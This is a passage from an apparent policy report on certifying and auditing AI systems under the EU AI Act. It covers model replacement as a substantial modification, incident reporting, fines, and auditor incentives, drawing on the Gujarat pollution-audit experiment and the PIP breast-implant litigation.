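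In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual recertifications it promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors could not have noticed the missing checks, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done them. The EU database is better in this respect, since anyone who opens an entry can see that a certificate has expired.

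For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A certification label increased respondents' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked. This is evidence that labels persuade people, not that the labelled systems deserve the trust. If a label raises trust in bad products as much as in good ones, it helps the makers of bad products.

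The CE marking avoids adverse selection because the law requires every high-risk system to carry it. For the same reason, it cannot help a buyer choose between two lawful products. Its value depends on whether authorities catch developers who misuse it. Voluntary certificates for hiring tools, which private auditors can sell, would be much more like TRUSTe's seal, because the developers with the weakest products may want them most.

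Rejected applicants may get more from Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision, based on a high-risk system's output, seriously affects them. The supermarket would have to explain what part the tool played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike a mark, this explanation would concern the applicant's own case, though it would not show whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.

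### A hiring tool gets a new model

The hiring tool in the earlier example runs on a language model that the software firm licenses from another company. Suppose that in March 2028 the supplier retires this model and moves its customers to a newer one. The software firm has not changed any of its own code, but the tool's main component is now different.

The firm must repeat the conformity assessment if this is a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. In the technical file, the firm planned for retraining every quarter, but not for a different underlying model. The system's purpose is still to rank applicants for shop jobs, so the firm must repeat the assessment only if the change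 affects compliance.

The Act's wording leaves room for argument here. Article 3(23) applies if compliance "is affected", which suggests that the firm can test the new model first and carry on if the results are acceptable. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes a broader recital, which covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. If changing the operating system can be enough to meet this test, changing the language model surely is. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

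Suppose the firm repeats its bias test. The old version recommended 31% of men and 27% of women, an impact ratio of 0.87. With the new model, it recommends 33% of men and 25% of women, a ratio of 0.76. The Act sets no minimum ratio, so this result does not automatically show a breach. But if the firm's own file had set a minimum of 0.80, the firm would find it difficult to argue that the change did not affect compliance.

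A firm that checks only group averages can also miss a large change in individual results. The two models might each recommend 3,600 of the 12,000 applicants in the test but agree on only 2,700. Another 900 would lose their recommendation and 900 would gain one, so 15% of the applicants would get a different result while the overall rate stayed the same.

The software firm decides for itself whether the change is substantial. If so, it must carry out a new self-assessment, even if only existing customers will use the modified tool. If not, it must still describe relevant changes in the technical file, but the public would probably never know about the decision. The firm has an obvious reason to decide that the change is not substantial, because that is cheaper. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and a plain rule on replacing the underlying model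 would be one of the most useful things to include.

The firm also needs to know about the replacement in time to test it. Its written agreement with the model's supplier could cover this, but the Act does not specify how much notice the supplier must give. A careful firm would negotiate a notice period and the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

A tool that was on sale before December 2027 keeps its exemption only until its design changes significantly. Replacing the model seems to count as such a change, though a developer could argue that it changes only a component, not the design.

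### Changes planned in advance

The firm could have avoided much of this by planning for the replacement. Under Article 3(23), changes foreseen or planned in the first assessment are not substantial modifications, whether or not the system learns from use. Article 43(4) makes a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the developer determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical file. That exception may not cover the tool in this example, which does not learn from use.

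Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, so a sentence such as "we may change the model" should not be enough. For the hiring tool, an adequate plan might allow a successor model from the same supplier if, on a fixed set of 12,000 applications, the whole 95% interval for the impact ratio stays above 0.80 and no more than 5% of applicants get a different result. If the new model failed either test, the firm would have to do a full assessment.

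The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the specific modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan, but changes outside the plan may need one.

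The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a device manufacturer's limits before the company can rely on them. A notified body would do much the same for the shop's face-recognition system, because the plan is part of the technical file. The developer of a hiring tool writes and approves its own plan, so it could set the minimum impact ratio at 0.60 and treat almost any new model as a planned change.

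### When is a changed system still the same system?

Ferrario treats reassessment as a version of an old philosophical puzzle about when an object that changes over time remains the same object. In his main example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the developer retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but different patients start to receive the same explanations. The developer insists it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians disagree.

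Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same only if its technical function, the requirements it is supposed to meet, and its overall level of performance on them all stay the same. The hospital system fails this test because the new fairness constraints and explanations changed its requirements, unless the developer had planned for them. He argues that the AI Act already contains most of the test, since it covers purpose and compliance, but lacks a measure of the overall level of performance.

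He proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into a score with a few broad bands. Developers would not need a new assessment for small fluctuations within a band, but they should consider one if the score drops to a lower band. This would also make their decisions easier to audit.

But a combined score can hide the change that matters most. Suppose the hiring tool's score is the average of its accuracy and its impact ratio. The old version has an accuracy of 0.80 and a ratio of 0.87, while the new one has 0.91 and 0.76. Both score 0.835, although women now do much worse. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the context and wants developers to declare and justify them. Separate minimums for each quality would be safer, because a gain in accuracy could not offset a loss in fairness.

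He identifies a more serious gap in his other argument, which concerns copies of a system in use at the same time. The AI Act has no rule for deciding when two systems outside product law count as the same. EU medicines law has long had such a rule, which lets a manufacturer rely on existing trials if its product is "essentially similar" to an authorised one.

Suppose the software firm lets two other companies sell its hiring tool under their own names, and a regulator finds that the original discriminates. The regulator can order the firm to correct every affected system it has put on the market. However, each company that rebrands the tool normally becomes the legal developer of its copy, in place of the original firm. The database lists the copies under different names and has no field to link them, so the regulator may have the original corrected without ever learning about the other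 two.

Ferrario's checklist would help regulators compare products field by field. He wants developers to record each system's purpose and exclusions, its metrics, test data and thresholds, and its current results, with a version identifier and a log of changes. He offers the checklist as a conceptual aid and has not tried it on real systems, but most of the fields cover information a competent developer should already have.

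### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires developers to systematically collect and analyse data on the performance of their high-risk systems for as long as the systems are in use, so that they can tell whether the systems still comply. The 2024 Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Union replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

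Deployers hold much of the evidence. The supermarket must monitor the tool according to the developer's instructions and pass information to the developer "where relevant". If the instructions do not require monthly figures on men and women, the developer may never receive them.

Even with good data, a problem can take a while to detect. Suppose the supermarket receives 500 applications from men and 500 from women in the first month with the new model, and the tool recommends 165 of the men and 125 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.92, which includes the old ratio of 0.87. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.81, which is entirely below the old ratio. A developer that combines data from ten such customers could therefore detect the decline in a month, while one employer might need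 most of a year.

If the supermarket has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the market surveillance authority. The developer must also report every "serious incident". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool.

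The developer must usually report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but must report sooner if it establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means harm to people's collective interests in several member states. These deadlines suit injuries caused by a machine better than discrimination by a hiring tool, because an injury is obvious on the day it happens, while discrimination may emerge only from months of statistics. Even then, the developer can argue for a long time that the statistics do not prove a breach.

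After reporting an incident, the developer must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is sensible for software that a developer can patch overnight, but it does not help much if another company controls the model. If that supplier has already retired the old version, investigators may be unable to reproduce the decisions that people complained about.

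### Losing a certificate or a product

If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. It must take proportionality into account and give reasons for its decision. It must then inform the other notified bodies and the authority that supervises it, but it does not have to inform the public.

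The developer has to keep its entry in the EU database up to date, but the form has no field for a suspended certificate. The status field shows whether a system is on the market, no longer sold or recalled. A shop manager who looks up a face-recognition system could therefore find a scan of a certificate that the notified body suspended the week before.

Market surveillance authorities can act whether or not a system has a certificate. They can order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which can include disabling a system that customers already use. For an online hiring tool, a recall could mean switching it off for every employer. If a developer fails to correct the problem adequately, the national authority must restrict or remove the system in its own country and inform the other national authorities. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within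 three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must also take appropriate action.

Article 82 allows an authority to order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. A certificate therefore does not protect a developer from intervention. If the shop's system meets every requirement but still causes guards to stop innocent customers every day, the authority can act without first proving that the notified body made a mistake.

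Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can also obtain a developer's documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system, and it must do so within a reasonable time. For hiring tools, this may be the most realistic way for an outside expert to examine a system that its developer assessed alone.

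If a national authority cannot get information about the general-purpose model behind a system, it can ask the AI Office, which must within 30 days supply any information it considers relevant. In the example of the replaced model, this could give the authority evidence that even the software firm does not have.

### Fines

The Act sets three maximum levels of fine for companies:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
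|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most duties of developers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. The July 2026 amendment extended the lower figure to small mid-caps for the two lesser categories. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for failing to assess its hiring tool, while a firm with a turnover of €8 million could pay at most €240,000.

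That limit protects small firms from ruin, but it can make cheating worthwhile. Skipping a €200,000 bias test would save the smaller firm money on average unless its chance of being caught was above 83%, which is far higher than any regulator achieves. A recall is a greater threat because the firm could lose every customer, so authorities that want to deter small developers should probably rely more on the threat of recalls than on fines.

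### The AI Office's inspection powers

The European Union's July 2026 amendment sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. During an inspection, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must obtain it.

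The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve relevant data. The power to order a company to preserve data could matter a great deal if the company is about to replace a model. The AI Office may bring in outside auditors and recover the cost of its work from a company that broke the rules.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. If a company ignores an order, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum based on turnover is €5 million a day.

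The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the companies' names and any penalties. The Act places no similar general duty on national authorities, which report their fines to the Commission once a year. An employer choosing a hiring tool might therefore not find out that a national regulator had fined the tool's developer.

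## How assessors are chosen, paid and held to account

The developer of a face-recognition system chooses the notified body that assesses it and pays the fee. Large platforms hire their auditors under the Digital Services Act, and an employer in New York City can choose any impartial auditor for a hiring tool. In all these cases, the assessor's income depends on companies that want a good result. Many assessors will be honest anyway, but lawmakers should not assume that all of them will be.

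### Four ways to organise verification

A government can have a public agency assess AI systems. In the EU, the market surveillance authority assesses biometric systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities. A government can also authorise private bodies, such as notified bodies, to carry out an assessment that the law prescribes. It can license verifiers that compete for clients and largely design their own checks. Or it can leave the market open, as New York City does, and require only that the auditor be impartial.

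Authorised bodies and licensed verifiers differ only in degree, because notified bodies also compete for clients. But legislation specifies what a notified body must examine, while a licensing scheme usually leaves more of the method to the verifier. Where a notified body's certificate is required, the developer cannot sell its system without it.

| Model | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who is liable for a bad assessment |
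|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The agency assigns its own staff | Taxpayers, or the developer through a fee | The agency, and the public if the law requires it | Usually the state, within limits set by national law |
| Authorised private body | Normally the developer | The developer | The developer and the body; authorities on request | The body, if national law allows victims to sue it |
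| Licensed verifier | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer | Whoever the licensing law names | The verifier, which can also lose its licence |
| Open market | The client | The client | The client, and the public if the law requires a summary | The auditor, mainly under its contract with the client |

A public agency doesn't risk losing clients by being strict, but it can be lax for other reasons. New York City's enforcement department found only one problem across 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

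In the other three models, the company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor. The law can still control who sees the result. If only the company sees it, it can withhold an unfavourable report, as some auditors in New York City said their clients had done. Requiring every report to be sent to the regulator prevents this, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to look for an assessor who will not write an unfavourable one.

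### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with pollution audits. From 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. The plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times, measured pollution and sent the report to both the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

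In practice, a plant could buy a favourable report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

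- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

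Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants outside the reform, where the auditors did not expect it. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, many of them just below the legal limit. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 80%.

Several audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reform. This suggests the arrangement changed the auditors' behaviour, rather than just attracting more honest auditors. Average pollution from the plants in the reform fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. That makes sense, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

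Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they could not tell from the random assignment which part caused its effects, although other evidence in their data suggests that pay for accuracy helped. The central fund consisted of money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test who would pay for a permanent scheme. Around 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit, and the reform did not clearly change that.

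Even so, the results weaken the case for schemes that rely on licences alone. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment would transfer to AI most easily, because neither depends on what the auditor measures. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer that needs an assessment and use the money to pay an assessor it chooses. The EU may come close to this where the Commission entrusts an assessment to a notified body, but the developer would still pay the body directly.

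An assessor's work is harder to re-check for AI systems than for waste water. Two technicians who sample the same water with the same equipment should get similar results, but an AI system may have changed by the time a second assessor tests it. To allow a re-check, the developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the version the first assessor tested, along with the data.

A second assessor who tests the same copy of a hiring tool on the same applications should get the same impact ratio as the first, provided that the tool always gives the same output for the same input. If each assessor collects new applications, honest results can differ a great deal. For a tool with a true ratio of about 0.80, two assessors who each test 1,000 men and 1,000 women could easily report 0.72 and 0.88 by chance, so one disagreement would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues dealt with similar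 variation in pollution by averaging each auditor's differences across nine pollutants.

Many questions about AI require judgement and can't be settled by repeating a measurement. If one assessor considers a tool's accuracy "appropriate" and another does not, neither has necessarily made a mistake. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker would then encourage assessors to guess what the re-checker will think. It would be safer to limit such bonuses to tests and calculations, and to have a panel review a sample of the judgements.

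A regulator could also test assessors by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat, where repeated readings worked well enough, but it may be the better method for AI. A regulator could give assessors a copy of a hiring tool altered to mark down applicants with career breaks, and check which assessors report the problem. The regulator would know the right answer because it had created the fault.

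The size of the market also matters. If re-checkers pick 20% of reports at random, an assessor who files k false reports has this chance of having at least one of them re-checked:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

An assessor who files five false reports has about a 67% chance of being caught. One who does only a few AI assessments a year and falsifies one has an 80% chance of escaping, so a regulator in a small market would have to re-check a much larger share of reports.

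Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them, for example by cutting off a plant's electricity. Better incentives for AI assessors would achieve much less if the authorities ignored their reports.

### The breast implants that passed their audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that needed approval from a notified body. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the implant's design, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. By then, PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel for more than a year.

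TÜV Rheinland examined the design file and audited the quality system. Its auditors, some from its French sister company, also visited PIP's purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. But PIP knew when they were coming, and its staff hid the unapproved gel before each visit. They also removed records of that gel's purchase from the company's database.

PIP did not, however, falsify its records for the approved gel, made by NuSil. According to a ruling by France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, 2023), those records showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. An auditor who compared the two figures would have known that the implants contained something else. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

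TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was not so simple. PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out the right gel and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland also cited an official report that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other manufacturers' until late 2009. These points are reasonable for partial shortfalls but less convincing for a year with no purchases.

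The French health products regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The health ministry advised women with the implants to have them removed as a precaution. Because PIP was in liquidation, many of the women sought compensation from the certifier instead.

### What the courts decided

In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a German patient's case that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical device directive then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But a notified body had to take the necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. The court left it to national law to determine whether patients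 could claim damages.

National courts then disagreed. In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) rejected the argument that the contract between PIP and its certifier also protected the patients. The court did accept that a notified body could be liable outside contract, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020).

French courts eventually went further. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault by the certifier, but the Cour de cassation later overturned that judgment. In 2021 the same appeal court found the certifier at fault in another group of cases. According to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the certifier should have compared gel purchases with production, and the mismatch called for surprise visits. The court admitted claims by 13,456 women and confirmed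 provisional payments of €3,000 each. It rejected 6,205 other claims because the documents did not show that the women had received the certified model.

Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a French appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each in February 2023. Three months later, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance, but overturned the order to compensate for all the harm since April 2001. The appeal court had contradicted itself by also finding that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The case then went to an appeal court in Lyon. A certifier may therefore have to pay only for harm that followed the audit at which it should have noticed the problem.

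TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that French criminal courts had found the certifier to be a victim of PIP's fraud. It also argues that a notified body's role was to check procedures, not to test finished products. Even if both points are true, the certifier could still be at fault, because a procedure for buying approved gel is clearly not working if the manufacturer buys none. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that French rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable.

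The article *Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices* argues that liability to patients is necessary to make certifiers do their duty. The case supports that, but it also shows how slowly liability works. French courts were still ruling on the certifier's responsibility 14 years after the fraud came to light. A lawsuit would be even harder for people wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, who would have to learn that the tool had rejected them, show that it was faulty, and prove that a careful assessor would have noticed the fault.

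### What an AI assessor could learn from PIP

An auditor could have exposed PIP by comparing its records of approved gel purchases, which it had not falsified, with the number of implants it made. AI assessors could similarly compare a developer's technical file with the bills from its cloud provider. For example, the file might state that a hiring tool was trained for 40 hours on eight processors, while the bills show ten times as much computing. An assessor who read only the file would miss this mismatch, even after weeks, but could find it within minutes by checking the bills. The extra computing may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments, or the developer may have trained the tool on data it left out of the file.

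The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits of the quality management system but does not mention unannounced ones. Surprise visits would probably reveal less about software than about a factory, because an engineer can switch to another version of a model in seconds. A better check would be for the assessor to send test cases to the live service through an ordinary customer's account and compare the results with those from the official test.

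### Rules for the certifiers

Assessors also need a standard for their own competence and conduct. For bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, that standard is ISO/IEC 42006:2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Certifiers must be impartial, and their auditors must understand AI. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide whether a certifier is fit for the work.

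ISO/IEC 42006 should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to sell credible certificates, but it covers only certificates for management systems, not for particular AI products. The client also still normally chooses and pays the certifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

In its defence, PIP's certifier argued that an earlier edition of the general standard required only periodic audits and samples unless the auditors knew of a problem. The Cour de cassation still found the certifier at fault, because the purchasing records contained evidence of a problem. Following ISO/IEC 42006 will probably not protect AI certifiers if they overlook something obvious.

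The UK government wants to turn AI assurance, its term for checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy, into a recognised profession. Its roadmap starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework for the skills that assessors need. A profession could help because each assessor would have a reputation, and eventually perhaps a qualification, that no single client controls. However, a voluntary code has little effect until clients or regulators require it. Qualifications may not be enough either, since Gujarat's auditors already had to hold relevant degrees.

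The government's advice is still vague about independence. Its risk management toolkit for AI in the public sector, published in September 2026, suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team", which could mean colleagues in the same agency or an outside laboratory.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose replacing the usual yes-or-no question about auditor independence with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The second matters when auditors use AI.

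| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The AI system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the supplier of the AI could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness that would expose later changes |
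| 3 | Someone other than the client appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component | Records from a protected computing environment that also makes fabrication detectable |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the client's AI model to do the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision, and say a conventional audit is enough for software that only scores applications for a human. But their point about shared technology would also apply to any assessor who asked a language model to review a hiring tool built on the same model. If the tool undervalues a foreign degree, the model reviewing it may well do the same.

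More reviewers do not solve this. Suppose that the shared technology causes every reviewer to miss a fault with probability c, and that each reviewer otherwise misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k reviewers all miss it is:

c + (1 − c)qᵏ

As the number of reviewers, k, grows, the share of faults they all miss approaches c but never falls below it. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and 90% of those misses come from the shared technology, c is 9%, so even a hundred reviewers would all miss the same 9% of faults. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% would both miss only 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that 9% is an upper limit, because real data on pairs of reviewers cannot show how many faults all reviewers would miss.

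They also estimated how often different audits would find and report a fault that the system itself had missed. An outside firm that used the client's model family would catch 8.9% in its weakest categories of fault. An internal team with different technology and well-protected evidence would catch at least 51.6%. On these figures, using different technology from the system being audited matters more than working for a separate firm.

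However, Ghanem and Al-Bander chose their inputs rather than measuring real audits. They assumed that an outside auditor paid by the client reports 90% of the faults it finds. The Gujarat figures suggest that this is too high. If 29% of all readings were false reports of compliance, the auditors reported at most 71% of violations, even if every plant was breaking the limits. The comparison is not exact, because the Gujarat auditors had probably never taken some of those readings, but it suggests that payment may matter more than the model assumes.

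The scheme also rates the EU too highly. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies the top grade for control, but a developer usually chooses and pays its notified body, an arrangement that earns a 2 by their own definition. They give the AI Act's self-assessment procedure a 1, although that grade requires a second team and the procedure does not. A developer whose engineers approve their own work should get a 0.

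### Who controls the evidence

An assessor with no financial ties to a developer may still depend on it for information. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to examine this problem. A company sells an AI system and decides how open to be about it and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The seller's expected penalty is:

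penalty × chance of harm × (p + Δ)

Here p is the chance that the seller's openness and the customer's monitoring will produce usable evidence, and Δ is the additional pressure from independent audits. The seller controls much of p, and more openness would cost it money and raise the expected penalty, so it provides only the minimum required documentation. Customers who cannot easily switch to a competitor gain less from monitoring, so they do less of it.

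In a worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when switching is difficult and there are no independent audits. Easier switching reduces it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. The formula implies that the audit rights alone would reduce it to zero in this example, however difficult switching was. But the result is zero because the chosen numbers make the pressure from audits as strong as certain detection.

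The model also assumes that independent audits work. It leaves out who pays the auditor and whether the auditor might want to please the seller. The results from Gujarat cover these questions. Together, the model and the results suggest that an assessor needs both a right to evidence and a reason to report it honestly.

### Proposals for the most advanced models

In the United States, the argument over licences has focused on companies that build the most advanced AI models. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not become law that year.

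Supporters of this approach hope that specialist verifiers will update their methods faster than a legislature can. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. But it would also give them a reason to choose lenient verifiers, who would offer the same protection for less work. People harmed by a badly certified model could lose part of their claim against the developer, so the scheme would need to let them sue the verifier or make the state act quickly against careless verifiers.

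Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a different bill in the US Congress that became public in October 2026. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, which would avoid a delay while the government set up a licensing system and would let small research groups take part. But a regulator would have no licence to withdraw from an evaluator that did poor work. Gujarat shows that a licence is not sufficient, but re-checks work better when a bad result has consequences, such as the loss of a licence.

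### What Australian submissions said

The responses to Australia's proposal, from October 2024, show how far apart people were on who should carry out the assessments under guardrail 10.

The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that self-assessment alone would not be enough for certification. It suggested third-party auditors for most high-risk systems and the relevant regulator for very high-risk ones. It also warned that no Australian industry had a mature capability for AI audits, and cited New York City's law as a cautionary example of a government requiring audits without making clear how they should work.

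The institute did not say in its comments on guardrail 10 who should choose or pay the auditors, but it recommended reducing the legal liability of organisations that had shown compliance. This carries the same risk as SB 813 if organisations can pick a lenient auditor.

The Australian Information Industry Association, the technology industry's main association, asked the government in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) not to require third-party audits and to let capable companies rely on internal processes. It argued that auditors of AI systems had no agreed professional standards and no body to enforce them. It also wanted Australia to align its assessments with those of other countries so that companies would not have to repeat the work.

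The association was right about the lack of standards in 2024. ISO/IEC 42006 has since filled the gap only for certifiers of management systems. Its argument is a better reason to introduce outside assessment gradually than to reject it, because few people will train as auditors or write standards for them if no company has to hire an auditor. The missing standards would also make a company's internal assessment less reliable.

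Consumers seemed to want outside checks. *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), a submission by the consumer group CHOICE, reports a survey of 1,058 Australian households in which 69% agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess the risks of AI products before release. A larger share, 77%, agreed that businesses should have to assess the risks themselves. As worded, the third-party proposal has the government arrange the assessment, which is closer to the reform in Gujarat than to the EU's system. The survey had no question about who should pay for it.

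ASIC, the country's financial regulator, supported mandatory guardrails in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) but worried about overlapping responsibilities. It preferred legal options that would give clear duties to the regulators already in charge of each field. That would fit the Human Technology Institute's idea of having regulators assess the riskiest systems. For example, a bank's credit-scoring tool could go to officials who already understand lending, although they would still need people who could test the software.

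## Costs, assessor shortages and the case for compulsion

Estimates of what the EU AI Act will cost a developer range from about €10,000 for one system to €600,000 in initial costs for a small firm. The gap depends mostly on whether the estimate includes a new quality management system.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed figures date from 2021, when the Commission had the think tank CEPS and two partners study the costs of the draft Act. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a completely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

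The Commission left this cost out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such a system, so counting it would be "misleading". That is plausible for a maker of hospital scanners, but less so for a start-up whose only product is a hiring tool. Even a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have to adapt its procedures, because that standard does not meet the Act's requirements.

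The costs per system are much smaller. A table in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* lists €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements, which would include the technical file and tests, and another €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. Verification adds €3,000 to €7,500. An audit of the quality management system costs €1,000 to €2,000 a day, and renewal costs €300 an hour.

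The example below covers four years, the longest a certificate for a listed use can last before reassessment. It uses amounts near the middle of each range, treats the recurring cost as annual and leaves out the audits.

| Cost over four years | One system | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| New quality management system | €260,000 | €260,000 |
| Maintaining it | €285,600 | €285,600 |
| Meeting the requirements at the start | €6,500 | €65,000 |
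| Recurring work on each system | €26,000 | €260,000 |
| Verification | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Total | €583,100 | €920,600 |
| Cost per system | €583,100 | €92,060 |

With fixed costs F, n systems and a separate cost v for each system, the formula is:

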